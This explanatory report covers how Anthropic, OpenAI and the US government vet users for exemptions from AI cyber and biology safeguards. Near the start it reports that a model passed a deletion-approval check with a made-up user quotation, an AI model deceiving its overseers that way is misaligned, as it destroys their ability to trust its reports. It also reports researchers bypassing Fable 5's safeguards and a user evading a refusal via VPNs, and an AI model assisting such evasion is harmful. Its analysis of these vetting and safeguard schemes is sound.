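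The scores are useful for comparing models, but they don't measure how often a real liar would succeed. The test also left out the classifiers, which would have stopped some of the requests. Still, Mythos 5.1 is the version for vetted users and has looser cyber classifiers, so the model's own caution matters more.

AI agents can also make false claims of authorisation. While Anthropic's staff were using Fable 5.1, the model needed a user's explicit approval to delete something, and it passed the check with a made-up quotation from the user. Anthropic found the model getting round restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. Even so, a company that can ask the user directly should not rely on an agent's report that the user gave permission.

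Companies can instead check the person before granting access. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares responses to two requests at different levels of access. The first request was for a working exploit for a published flaw. GPT-5.5 refused under its standard safeguards but wrote the exploit for a user with trusted access. The second request was to try the exploit on a live target. GPT-5.5 refused this even with trusted access, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive version for specialised work, built the exploit and tried it on a test service.

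Neither request mentioned permission, so the answer depended on the account's level of access, not on what the user claimed. This makes the initial check important, because an approved user may no longer have to justify each request.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's scheme had a single level of access until 6 October 2026, when the company divided it into three tiers. The table is based on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

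| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming reported flaws | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Authorised testing of critical systems, such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Approved users | No default limit for organisations; an individual's access covers only that person | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
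| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

A red team is a group that attacks an organisation's systems, with permission, to test its defences. Members of Project Glasswing, an earlier Anthropic scheme for securing critical software, move into the top tier, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

Every tier prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system), physical damage, extortion and election interference. Anthropic also prohibits any request with "stated malicious intent", though this rule is unlikely to catch people who hide their intent.

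Individuals prove their identity with an official photo document and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations supply their legal name, address and registration number. Everyone describes their security work. For Defense Access, little more is necessary, but for Red Team Access the evidence depends on the applicant:

- **A company's own red team** must prove that the company has a security programme, for example with a recognised certificate or a paid scheme for reporting flaws that has run for at least a year. It also names the team and its leader, and confirms that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Finally, it shows the testers' certifications, public work or a redacted report.
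- **A government red team** provides much the same evidence about its testers and the approval of tests, but does not have to prove that it has a security programme.
- **A testing firm** needs one proof in its own name, such as an accreditation, full membership of an international forum of incident-response teams, or a recent credit for finding a flaw in the public CVE catalogue.
- **A smaller testing firm** without any of these must meet several other requirements together, described below.

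Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as a public registry or a certificate issuer's own page. A screenshot or a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. Independent checks avoid the mistake made by the sellers who accepted GAO's forged licence.

Much of the remaining checking relies on attestation. Applicants for Red Team Access must attest that they carry out background checks, use devices the organisation controls, restrict outgoing network connections and use sign-in methods that resist phishing. Specialized Access adds single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection. In Anthropic's developer console, software enforces a few of the conditions, though it cannot as easily confirm that a background check took place. A workspace stays inactive until its settings meet the requirements, and an organisation that exceeds its user limit loses access in every workspace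 until it is back within the limit.

Anthropic normally requires members to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse. People may review conversations that its automated systems flag. Organisations that are already exempt from data retention for Fable or Mythos models can stay exempt for internal use of the programme, which leaves Anthropic with fewer records for investigating them if something goes wrong. Anthropic also plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control.

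For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews each organisation in depth "in collaboration with the US government", but does not say whether officials can veto an applicant. An applicant must show that it has authority to test critical systems and must specify what it cannot do with Red Team Access. Operating a power grid or a bank is not enough, because Defense Access suits most such operators.

An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gave reasons for turning organisations away, including the risk that someone would divert the capabilities or that a government would compel the organisation to hand over access. Anthropic was also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. American machine-gun law, by contrast, exempts the police. Still, Anthropic does not exclude governments altogether, as its provision for government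 red teams shows.

### OpenAI's Blue and Red tiers

OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, developed from Trusted Access for Cyber, which in May 2026 had three levels: GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards, GPT-5.5 with trusted access, and GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI still describes Daybreak Access as its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which now has two tiers above the standard one.

Daybreak Blue is for work such as analysing malware, reviewing code and checking that fixes work. Individuals, businesses and governments can apply. Daybreak Red covers advanced security assessments and controlled research into flaws. According to OpenAI, only businesses can currently get access to Red through the normal process, though some individuals may have access as an exception.

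A tier loosens the safeguards on only some models. Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but the newer GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the user has Red. GPT-6 Cyber requires separate approval on top of Red, and organisations can connect their own software to it only from internet addresses on an approved list. A Blue user can also get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Astra, but only in a workspace with Red approval.

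Access is off by default, even after approval. An administrator first has to enable it for particular employees or software projects, and the user or software then has to select it for the request. This stops an organisation from accidentally giving reduced safeguards to its whole staff, but does little to stop a dishonest employee who already has permission to turn on access. Anthropic's business customers also have to assign access on most products, but access turns on automatically on its individual and Team plans.

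Individuals applying to OpenAI for access must be at least 18, have a paid plan, verify their identity and protect their account with a physical security key whose credentials cannot be copied to another device. The key makes it harder for a stranger to use a verified person's account in much the way Larry Wayne Harris used his employer's permit, but the verified person can still lend the key to someone else.

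OpenAI publishes less than Anthropic about what evidence is enough. It may ask about an organisation's security capabilities, its planned work and the workspace it will use. OpenAI then weighs identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. This is closer to a broad standard than Anthropic's lists, which are more like a rule, although meeting them doesn't guarantee approval.

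OpenAI prohibits compromising a system with malicious intent, without proper authorisation or beyond what the owner authorised. Daybreak does not change an organisation's existing data-retention settings. If OpenAI has agreed to keep none of an organisation's data, the organisation must set up a separate form of safety processing before its software can use GPT-6 Cyber.

### A small testing firm applies

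Suppose a five-person firm has tested local companies' networks for three years. It has no accreditation and no credit in the CVE catalogue, but two of its testers hold recognised certifications in offensive security. It wants an AI model to help test its clients' networks.

The firm applies to Anthropic for Red Team Access from an Enterprise or developer account, because the Team plan offers only Defense Access. It gives its registration number and describes its work. As a smaller firm, it must have been registered for at least a year, publish information about its services, and have at least two certified testers. It must also supply a redacted contract document, a redacted test report, or a client reference, from the past 12 months. Anthropic can give it Defense Access while the review continues.

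These requirements would seriously hinder someone who set up a sham company last month, but they would be less of an obstacle to a criminal group that could wait a year and recruit certified testers. They would also exclude an honest firm that was in its first year or had only one certified tester, unless it had one of the stronger proofs. Redaction protects the firm's earlier client, but it can also remove the name of the person who could confirm that the work took place.

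At OpenAI, an administrator applies for Red on the firm's behalf. The normal process would offer a tester applying alone only Blue. The firm can describe its experience, but it has no published checklist to measure that experience against.

The table shows where each scheme checks the conditions on which an exemption can depend.

| Condition | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What the item is | The tier sets which kinds of cyber work the safeguards allow | The tier and the model together set how strict the safeguards are |
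| How much there is | Red Team Access covers at most 75 people, including every administrator | Administrators choose which users and projects have access |
| Who receives it | Registration, certifications and evidence of recent work | A review of the organisation and its capabilities |
| What it is for | A description beforehand, and monitoring of retained data afterwards | A description beforehand, and safeguards that remain active afterwards |

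The strongest checks are on who the firm is, because a registry or certifying body can confirm the answers. A cap on the number of users limits how many people could misuse or leak the access, but not how much any one of them could do, since one tester with an AI agent might attack many systems.

As with chemicals and electrical switches, purpose is the hardest condition to check. A certificate proves that a tester has certain skills, but those skills are also useful to criminals. A firm's earlier contract is not evidence that the owner of the next network will authorise a test.

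### Why work for clients is harder

Approval for Red Team Access would not yet let the firm use Claude on a client's network. By default, Anthropic's programme covers only internal use, which means work on an organisation's own code, products and systems, and independent searches for flaws within the programme's rules. Work for customers is external use, which requires a separate application for each service or product. The firm can submit these applications only after joining the programme.

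External use involves someone the AI company has not vetted. The client might not own the network it asks the firm to attack, or might want to use the findings to commit a crime. The firm might also sell its access to people who could not have qualified for it themselves, which would be diversion.

The most direct check would be to ask the system's owner whether they authorised the test, the equivalent of telephoning the hospital in the Karni case. Neither company describes doing this for each test. Anthropic asks companies' own red teams and government teams to confirm that someone with authority approves their tests in advance, but its published evidence lists for testing firms do not include that confirmation. A firm that serves clients must also accept a partner addendum, which may cover this. Contacting every owner would slow the work, and some clients would object to a third company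 learning about their tests.

Anthropic instead divides external use by how much control the customer has over the model:

- **Managed service.** The firm's own staff operate the model and review the results. Customers receive only finished work, such as a report, and never see the model's raw output.
- **Constrained product.** Customers use something built on the model, such as a scanner, but cannot direct the model or see its raw output.
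- **Unconstrained product.** This covers any other product for customers, for example one in which they can write their own instructions to the model.

The invented firm needs approval to offer a managed service. It must explain how the service runs and what customers receive, and name a security contact and a company officer who takes responsibility. Anthropic aims to decide in about a week. Anthropic also accepts applications for constrained products, but only with Defense Access and data retention. It does not yet allow unconstrained products. A firm that serves customers without approval breaks the programme's terms and can lose its access.

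A constrained product is a little like denatured alcohol, altered to suit only the permitted use. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access for AI-Assisted Security Audits* describes one design in which users receive set outputs, such as a flaw or a repair, and the model refuses requests to steal data. The method has limits, since an attacker could also use a description of an unrepaired flaw.

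OpenAI forbids Daybreak customers to resell access, build it into a product or pass it to external users. An organisation that already serves customers must restrict Daybreak to projects and staff that do only internal work. For external work, OpenAI refers companies to its Daybreak Partner Program.

OpenAI's rules allow Daybreak on systems that a user does not own, if the user has explicit authorisation to test them. That seems to describe penetration testing exactly. But OpenAI also says an organisation cannot use Daybreak for its customers. Even if the invented firm's staff ran the model themselves and gave clients no access, the rules don't make clear whether this would count as internal use. It would be safer for the firm to ask OpenAI or apply to the partner programme.

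Both companies also rely on businesses to keep internal security work separate from services for their own customers. A business can create a separate Anthropic workspace for internal security work and keep its customer traffic outside it. This is not possible on a Team plan, where access applies to every user, so Anthropic tells organisations on that plan not to serve customers until Anthropic has approved the service.

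### What is known about misuse

Neither company's description of its programme gives figures for misuse by approved users or for members removed for breaking the rules. Neither describes an undercover test like GAO's. Anthropic's retained data should help it count the misuse it detects, but a user who falsely claims a client's permission may look just like a genuine tester.

OpenAI has disclosed one technical problem in its identity verification, which it called its own error. It fixed the problem, removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts, and asked the users to apply again. OpenAI did not state in its notice how many accounts were affected or whether anyone ineligible had gained access, so the notice is evidence that verification can fail, but not that anyone misused the access.

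### Harmless work that gets blocked

More information is available about false positives (blocks on legitimate work). When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that the safeguards would redirect requests to another model in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure includes correct blocks, so it is not a false-positive rate (The Hacker News, 2026). It is also an average over all users, many of whom never do security work, so a security team could have a much higher share of its sessions interrupted.

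Anthropic's rate of blocking has changed with each release. After the June 2026 export controls temporarily took Fable 5 off the market, Anthropic brought it back with a new classifier that flagged harmless coding and debugging more often, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5*. In July, Anthropic expected Opus 5's classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's, SecurityWeek reports. On one benchmark, 42% of tasks triggered the classifiers with Fable 5, compared with 5% with Opus 5, according to thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*.

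Fable 5.1 followed in September. To measure its false positives, Anthropic sampled cyber-related conversations with older models and had an AI grader pick out the purely defensive ones. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5 but more than Opus 5. This is useful evidence about work that looks harmless, but it provides little evidence about authorised penetration testing, which looks like an attack, because the grader would have to know that the tester had permission to count a block as a mistake.

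A few security firms using the newest models said that safeguards hindered their defensive work but didn't meaningfully prevent it, according to CyberScoop's *Where’s the Trump administration line on AI regulation?* (2026). One executive complained that OpenAI's tool would scan only local files, although developers often work with code stored elsewhere. Because the sample was small and at least one of the firms already had trusted access, their experience may not be typical of firms outside the programmes.

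Both companies warn that approved members may still have legitimate requests refused, either because the work falls outside their tier or because of an error in the safeguards.

### Wrong refusals and delays

Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, which describes the programme as of July 2026, acknowledged that the company expected to reject some eligible applicants by mistake, and offered an appeal form. Under the current rules, rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, ideally with stronger evidence. OpenAI's support staff cannot overturn a verification decision or explain the checks behind it, though some applicants get another attempt. Neither company's programme documents give a rate of wrongful refusals.

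Anthropic has changed its published waiting times along with the tiers. In July it aimed to answer within two business days, and in early October within seven. It now aims for two days for Defense Access and two weeks for Red Team Access, but says high demand is slowing Red Team reviews. It does not give the actual average wait. OpenAI sets no target and says only that timing depends on the wider review and account setup.

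For the invented firm, Anthropic's targets add up to a wait of about three weeks before it can use Red Team Access for a client, or longer with the current backlog. That is acceptable for a test planned months ahead but too slow for a company under attack. The blogger thezvi was surprised that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, had apparently tried to respond to a security incident using only the commercial version of Claude, without the programme's exemption. Even the two-day target for Defense Access is slow in an emergency, so organisations that expect to need the exemption have to apply before an incident.

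## How do AI companies check claims of legitimate biological research?

AI companies mostly vet organisations rather than individual biologists, because a researcher's institution can confirm who works there and what they are supposed to be studying. The companies then rely on the institution to take responsibility for its staff. This is the nearest equivalent in biology to the check used for penetration tests, where the owner of a network can confirm beforehand that it gave permission. Nobody owns a virus in that sense.

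The content of a request is weak evidence of its purpose. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples of useful medicine that began with dangerous material. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the developers of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated toxic parts of a snake venom that makes blood pressure crash. Someone planning harm can present their work as this kind of research, and Anthropic thinks sophisticated actors know how to do so.

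### From manual exemptions to a programme

Anthropic first granted exemptions by hand. Its safeguards report of May 2025 describes users who were exempt from its biology classifiers after manual vetting.

Exemptions became important to many more people in June 2026, when Anthropic released Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's tests suggested that the model could give a malicious user significant help unavailable elsewhere. Waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months.

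In August Anthropic rewrote the rules that define what the classifier should block, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5 then passed biology questions to Opus 5, a weaker model, about 85% less often. This mainly helped students, healthcare staff, and people asking about symptoms or laboratory results. Professional researchers gained much less because requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5.

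Anthropic created the Life Sciences Verification Program for life sciences researchers. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the company originally planned to give selected researchers Fable 5 without its biology and chemistry safeguards. The eventual programme is more cautious. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that participants use Mythos 5.1 with a different set of biology safeguards, designed for professional research, and that all its other safeguards stay in place. A biologist in the programme therefore gets no extra help with writing software exploits.

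At first, only invited American organisations could take part, R&D World reports. By November, researchers could apply for access to the newer Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The programme also covers Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic's usage policy makes access subject to programme-specific criteria. The Mythos 5.1 announcement describes the participants as vetted but does not list the evidence they had to supply, whereas the cyber programme publishes detailed lists.

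The US government helped to develop the programme. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, from August, reports that the first participants had enrolled, and the company later said it was coordinating with the government to admit more American and foreign partners. Neither announcement explains whether officials examine applications or can reject them, so a foreign laboratory might satisfy Anthropic and still have to wait for a US government decision.

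Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse. It does not mention offering life scientists the exemption that some members of the cyber programme have.

Biologists outside the programme lose some useful capabilities. In one test, Anthropic asked Mythos 5.1 to design proteins that would attach to 12 targets, an early step in developing many drugs. Nearly 50% of the designs worked in the laboratory, compared with a typical 10–15%. On a later protein-design benchmark, however, Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 82.6%, close to the 85.1% scored by Mythos 5.2. For such work, an exemption from the safeguards on an Opus model may be almost as useful as access to Mythos.

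Anthropic has also considered exemptions for particular projects. Anthropic's *Rare disease research grants* offered credits for its generally available models and noted that projects likely to trigger the biology classifiers "may be eligible for exemptions". Assessing a project gives the company a specific plan to compare later requests against, but it takes more work than approving an organisation once.

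### OpenAI's two routes

OpenAI concedes in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. It now offers organisations two main ways round them. Trusted Access for Biology Research covers its mainline models, and GPT-Rosalind is a separate family of models built for the life sciences. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers within that family.

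| Route | Models | Intended work |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted Access for Biology Research | OpenAI's mainline models | Biology research that fits the organisation's mission |
| GPT-Rosalind, Discovery tier | Rosalind 5.5, with its own safeguards and stricter monitoring than Research | Everyday science, such as reviewing literature, analysing data and planning experiments |
| GPT-Rosalind, Research tier | GPT-5.5 Rosalind Research and, for a limited set of organisations, GPT-6 Rosalind Research | Frontier biological research |

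For the first route, OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires applicants to have a verifiable identity and affiliation, and the authority to apply for their organisation. OpenAI can ask for more documents before or at any time after approval. Approved uses include vaccine development, public health work, supervised teaching and regulatory compliance, but each organisation may do only what it described in its application.

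The organisation also ticks boxes to confirm that it has channels for reporting misconduct, basic controls on insider risk and a named person who oversees access. It must tell OpenAI within 24 hours about any suspected misuse or unauthorised access. A false attestation is a breach of contract, and OpenAI can respond by ending access without a refund.

The criteria for GPT-Rosalind are similar but more demanding. According to OpenAI's *Request access*, an organisation must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, govern it well, and limit access to people with a defined and approved need. The person applying undergoes a government ID check and supplies basic information about the business. OpenAI also verifies businesses and runs compliance checks, but it still has to judge whether the proposed research is credible.

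An authorised employee can submit the application, but a verified owner or administrator of the organisation's account must accept the terms before anyone can use the model. This requirement makes it harder for an employee to get access in an employer's name without the employer's knowledge, as Larry Wayne Harris did. It offers less protection in a small company, where one person may hold both roles.

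One university department's approval also does not cover people in other departments, even if they have a university email address. An organisation approved for the Discovery tier needs a further review before it can use the Research tier. Organisations in either tier may not share access with outsiders or build it into a product for customers.

OpenAI announced in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* that select American government and allied institutions can use GPT-Rosalind for approved work in areas such as biodefence and public health. OpenAI does not put these institutions through the checks it applies to businesses.

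### When vetting is the primary safeguard

A company that has vetted its users still has to decide how much the model should refuse. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (June 2026) describes an unusually permissive choice. OpenAI trained the model not to refuse sophisticated biology questions and calls trusted access the "primary safeguard". It also chose not to use the automated monitors that can block unsafe answers in real time on its widely available models.

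OpenAI has still trained the model to refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon. It also looks for misuse after granting access, using classifiers, account information and, where available, specialist reviewers. The reviewers consider whether the work still fits the purpose OpenAI approved. If it doesn't, OpenAI can ask for an explanation, restrict access or revoke it.

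If a sham research company passes the vetting, the model should still refuse when an employee openly asks for help with a weapon. But if the employee asks a series of questions that each look like ordinary research, the model will probably answer, because OpenAI trained it to answer such questions. Monitoring may reveal the pattern later, and OpenAI can then close the account, but the user will already have the answers.

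The harm would depend on how much more the model can do than one that anyone can use. OpenAI ran GPT-Rosalind-5.5 through six tests of risky biological capabilities and published its scores alongside those of GPT-5.5, the general model it is based on. The specialised model did better on three. Its clearest gain was in finding mistakes in unpublished laboratory procedures, where it scored 53% against 44%. It did slightly worse on the other three, including a test of virology troubleshooting, where it scored 51% against 54%. OpenAI had not specifically trained it on virology or on creating biological threats.

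On these figures, admitting the wrong customer in June was dangerous mainly because the model would refuse fewer requests, since it was not much more knowledgeable. That is still a serious danger, because OpenAI rates both models "High" in biological and chemical capability, its second-highest category after "Critical". The comparison may be out of date for Research customers who now have GPT-6 Rosalind Research.

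The tests in OpenAI's system card measure how well the model troubleshoots experiments and designs DNA, but not how often reviewers approve unsuitable applicants. Undercover applications like GAO's would test this vetting, which is the safeguard OpenAI relies on most.

Discovery tier customers get Rosalind 5.5 with additional safeguards and closer monitoring. This reduces the harm a mistaken approval could do, so OpenAI can approve an organisation for routine work without trusting it as much as a Research customer.

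### Specialised tools and finer levels

Besides chatbots, biologists use specialised AI tools that predict the shape of a protein or design a new one, and developers have released many of these openly. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 open-source design and folding tools for its protein experiment. Controls on Mythos do not restrict those tools, and developers cannot withdraw copies that people have already downloaded.

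In January 2026 NTI proposed a managed access framework that assigns biological AI tools to different levels of access. This avoids treating every program that handles biological data as equally dangerous, but someone has to judge each tool before its release and again as people find new uses for it. A developer who wants many users has a reason to choose a level with few restrictions.

*Know Your Scientist*, a proposal from February 2026, concentrates on the user. It borrows from the checks that banks carry out on their customers and has three layers:

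- **Institutional identity.** A research institution vouches for the scientist. This helps to establish who the person is, but an institution may know little about what each member of staff asks an AI tool.
- **Output screening.** Software examines what the tool produces, for instance by comparing a designed sequence with known dangerous ones. It may miss a harmful design that resembles nothing in the database.
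- **Monitoring of behaviour.** The provider looks for activity that does not fit the declared research. This can reveal a change of purpose after approval, though research often changes direction for honest reasons.

The layers make up for some of each other's weaknesses. A dishonest employee with a genuine affiliation would pass the first but might fail the second or third. *Know Your Scientist* proposes this design but does not establish how many dishonest users it would catch or how many honest ones it would delay. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 already has versions of the first and third layers but does not block outputs in real time.

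Another proposal, BioTIER, would separate content that a model should refuse to give anyone from content that it could give to verified scientists. OpenAI similarly refuses to help even approved customers with weapons. But it describes the forbidden requests as "malicious", and whether a request is malicious depends partly on what the user wants. A list of forbidden content would apply whatever the user's stated purpose, so it would still offer some protection if vetting failed.

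Deciding what belongs on that list is difficult. A fraudulent user can still learn a great deal if the list is short, but with a long list the model will refuse some vaccine researchers even after they have proved who they are. A separate approval for a named project, like SecureDNA's certificates, might work better for those researchers.

### Does an institution's approval prove enough?

An AI company can check more about a university or drug company than about a stranger with an account, because the institution has an address, a reputation and usually somebody responsible for safety. But relying on institutions favours organisations that are already large and well documented, and many of those are in rich countries.

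A virology laboratory at an American university that wants help with a local outbreak can apply for OpenAI's Rosalind Academic Plan, which is only for US universities. A virologist at a Kenyan university who wants the same help needs an institution with an Enterprise or Business agreement, good security and formal controls on insider risk. Anthropic's programme also began with American organisations. Anthropic offers scientists free and discounted subscriptions worldwide, but when it announced them in August, it still limited biologists to Opus models.

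Both companies can reply that they are starting small and plan to expand. A gradual start is reasonable when a mistake could be catastrophic, although it does not help a scientist facing an outbreak now. OpenAI has also tried to reach beyond large institutions through its *Rosalind Biodefense Program*, which invites applications from academic teams, nonprofits and small to midsized companies. These applicants may have a strong project but no compliance department. More of them would get access if the companies approved projects, or let a trusted scientific body vouch for smaller laboratories, instead of requiring each applicant to build the controls of a large company.

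The other objection is that an institution's approval is weak evidence of the intentions of the people inside it. Harris worked for the laboratory whose permit he used. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory, was responsible for the 2001 anthrax letters. A check on his employer would have shown only that he worked at one of the most respected institutions in the field.

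Supporters of institutional checks can reply that the checks are meant to work alongside other safeguards. OpenAI requires GPT-Rosalind customers to limit access to staff with a legitimate need, control insider risk and remove people who no longer need the model. A named supervisor may notice that a cancer researcher has started asking about an unrelated pathogen. These measures give an honest institution a fair chance of catching a dishonest employee if it carries them out.

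These checks are much less useful if the institution itself is the problem. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) describes five cases of worrying biological research between late 2025 and mid-2026. In one, a user affiliated with a military research institute asked for help with a grant application for work to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Claude refused, and the user then tried to reach less restricted models through VPNs, which disguise where a connection comes from.

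This user's affiliation made the request more alarming. Anthropic's classifiers flagged the request because of its content, and the attempt to get round the refusal was further evidence. The case supports checking requests and behaviour as well as employers, but it does not prove that the institute was developing a weapon. Leong notes that vaccine research can use the same methods, and Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists and institutions partly to avoid harming legitimate work.

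Such cases may become harder to investigate once customers can store their own data. Anthropic's automated monitoring will continue, but by default the customer will carry out any human review. A university would have good reason to investigate a rogue employee, but an institute running a secret weapons programme would be reviewing conversations it had authorised.

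## What do government controls on AI models and chips exempt?

AI companies design their vetting around evidence they can collect. In June 2026, the US government imposed a condition on Anthropic that the company could not check, so it shut out everyone, including the people the government had meant to exempt.

### A licence for foreign users

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Researchers at Amazon then bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release.

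On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it now needed a licence before letting any foreign person use either model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that "foreign person" covers anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, as well as organisations incorporated elsewhere. The requirement applied wherever the person was and covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, while American users were in effect exempt.

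Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence for something, and other departments had not reviewed it. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told Congress that other departments don't necessarily review these letters as they do licence applications, S&P Global (2026) reports.

The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and took effect immediately. The company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users that night.

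Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations listed in an annex to a second letter, to those organisations' foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), and the restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place.

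Commerce lifted the controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic had promised to look for security risks and report them, to disclose malicious use of the models, and to work with the government on how it releases future ones. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that Commerce can reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic breaks these promises or circumstances change. Anthropic kept consulting the government about which other partners should get Mythos 5, although it no longer needed a licence to supply them.

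### A condition that Anthropic could not check

An AI company usually knows a customer's email address, payment details and internet address. An internet address roughly indicates where a person is, but using it to sort customers would put both a French student in Boston and an American on holiday in Paris in the wrong group. Business accounts are harder still to sort, because a firm incorporated in Delaware may employ engineers from a dozen countries. Even a passport would not always be enough, since a foreign citizen may be a lawful resident.

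Anthropic could have checked some people, since its cyber programme already asks individual applicants for photo identification. But its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* described a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and the company had no time to build a system for checking them.

A supplier that cannot check whether customers meet a condition can take their word for it or turn everyone away. Most of the sellers described so far took the customer's word, which created loopholes. Anthropic faced penalties if it gave access to an ineligible person, so it turned everyone away, and Americans could not use their exemption. More than 100 cybersecurity researchers objected that the ban was hampering legitimate defensive work, according to Baran.

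The second letter worked better because Anthropic could check customers against a list. It also covered the foreign staff of listed organisations, so nobody had to sort colleagues by nationality. The officials who wrote the list had to make the hard decision about who deserved access. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) quotes Anthropic describing the chosen organisations as American ones that "operate and defend critical infrastructure".

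Nationality was also a rough guide to danger, since the first letter required a licence for a hospital's security team in Germany but not for an American criminal. The case for acting at all is also disputed. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* also describes the capabilities in Amazon's report as well short of cutting-edge.

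Kessler testified that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within Commerce. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and improved safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. An outsider cannot tell whether officials knew of something worse without seeing the government's evaluation. Members of Congress had asked for the department's evaluation method on 18 June, in a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026).

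### Is using a model an export?

Foreigners could previously use American software over the internet largely free of export controls. The Commerce Department advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export if the user does not receive the underlying technology or source code. Companies relied on this advice, which was still on the department's website in June 2026.

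Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". The dispute is over whether answering a prompt releases either. Someone who uses Fable 5 sees its answers but never its weights, the numbers learned in training that, together with the model's design, make up the working model.

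Commerce could reply that access to a model's answers is enough to count as a controlled release, because a rival can train its own model on millions of them, a practice known as distillation. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing because the deemed-export rule does not cover compiled programs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes recover the source code from them. If that possibility does not make a compiled program a controlled release, distillation is a weak reason to treat access to a model as one.

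Mayer Brown points to a bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the Commerce Department power over remote access. Its existence suggests that Congress thinks the department lacks that power now. The law firm accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but says that using that worry to require a licence for every foreign person in every country is unprecedented.

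Counting remote use of a model as an export could mean that a great many ordinary cloud services need licences, but not counting it leaves foreign remote users outside the controls, however dangerous the model. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the directive set aside, and the Commerce Department lifted the controls a week later.

### The voluntary framework

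Ten days before the first letter, President Trump signed an executive order that was supposed to avoid licensing. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may help choose those partners.

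The order expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence for releasing a model, but after June a company might hesitate to decline the order's route. Kessler told Congress that developers now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow it. At the administration's request, OpenAI had already limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*).

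Officials presented the finished framework to AI companies at the White House on 4 August. People briefed on the meetings told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and "national security risks", but does not clearly define either term. During the review, the developer is to keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its employees' access and log who uses it.

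The framework exempts open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and modify. It also states that nothing in it restricts an open model after release. These details come from anonymous sources, but *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) and *Trump advisers tell AI firms open-weight models will not be put through* (The Business Times) describe the exemption similarly.

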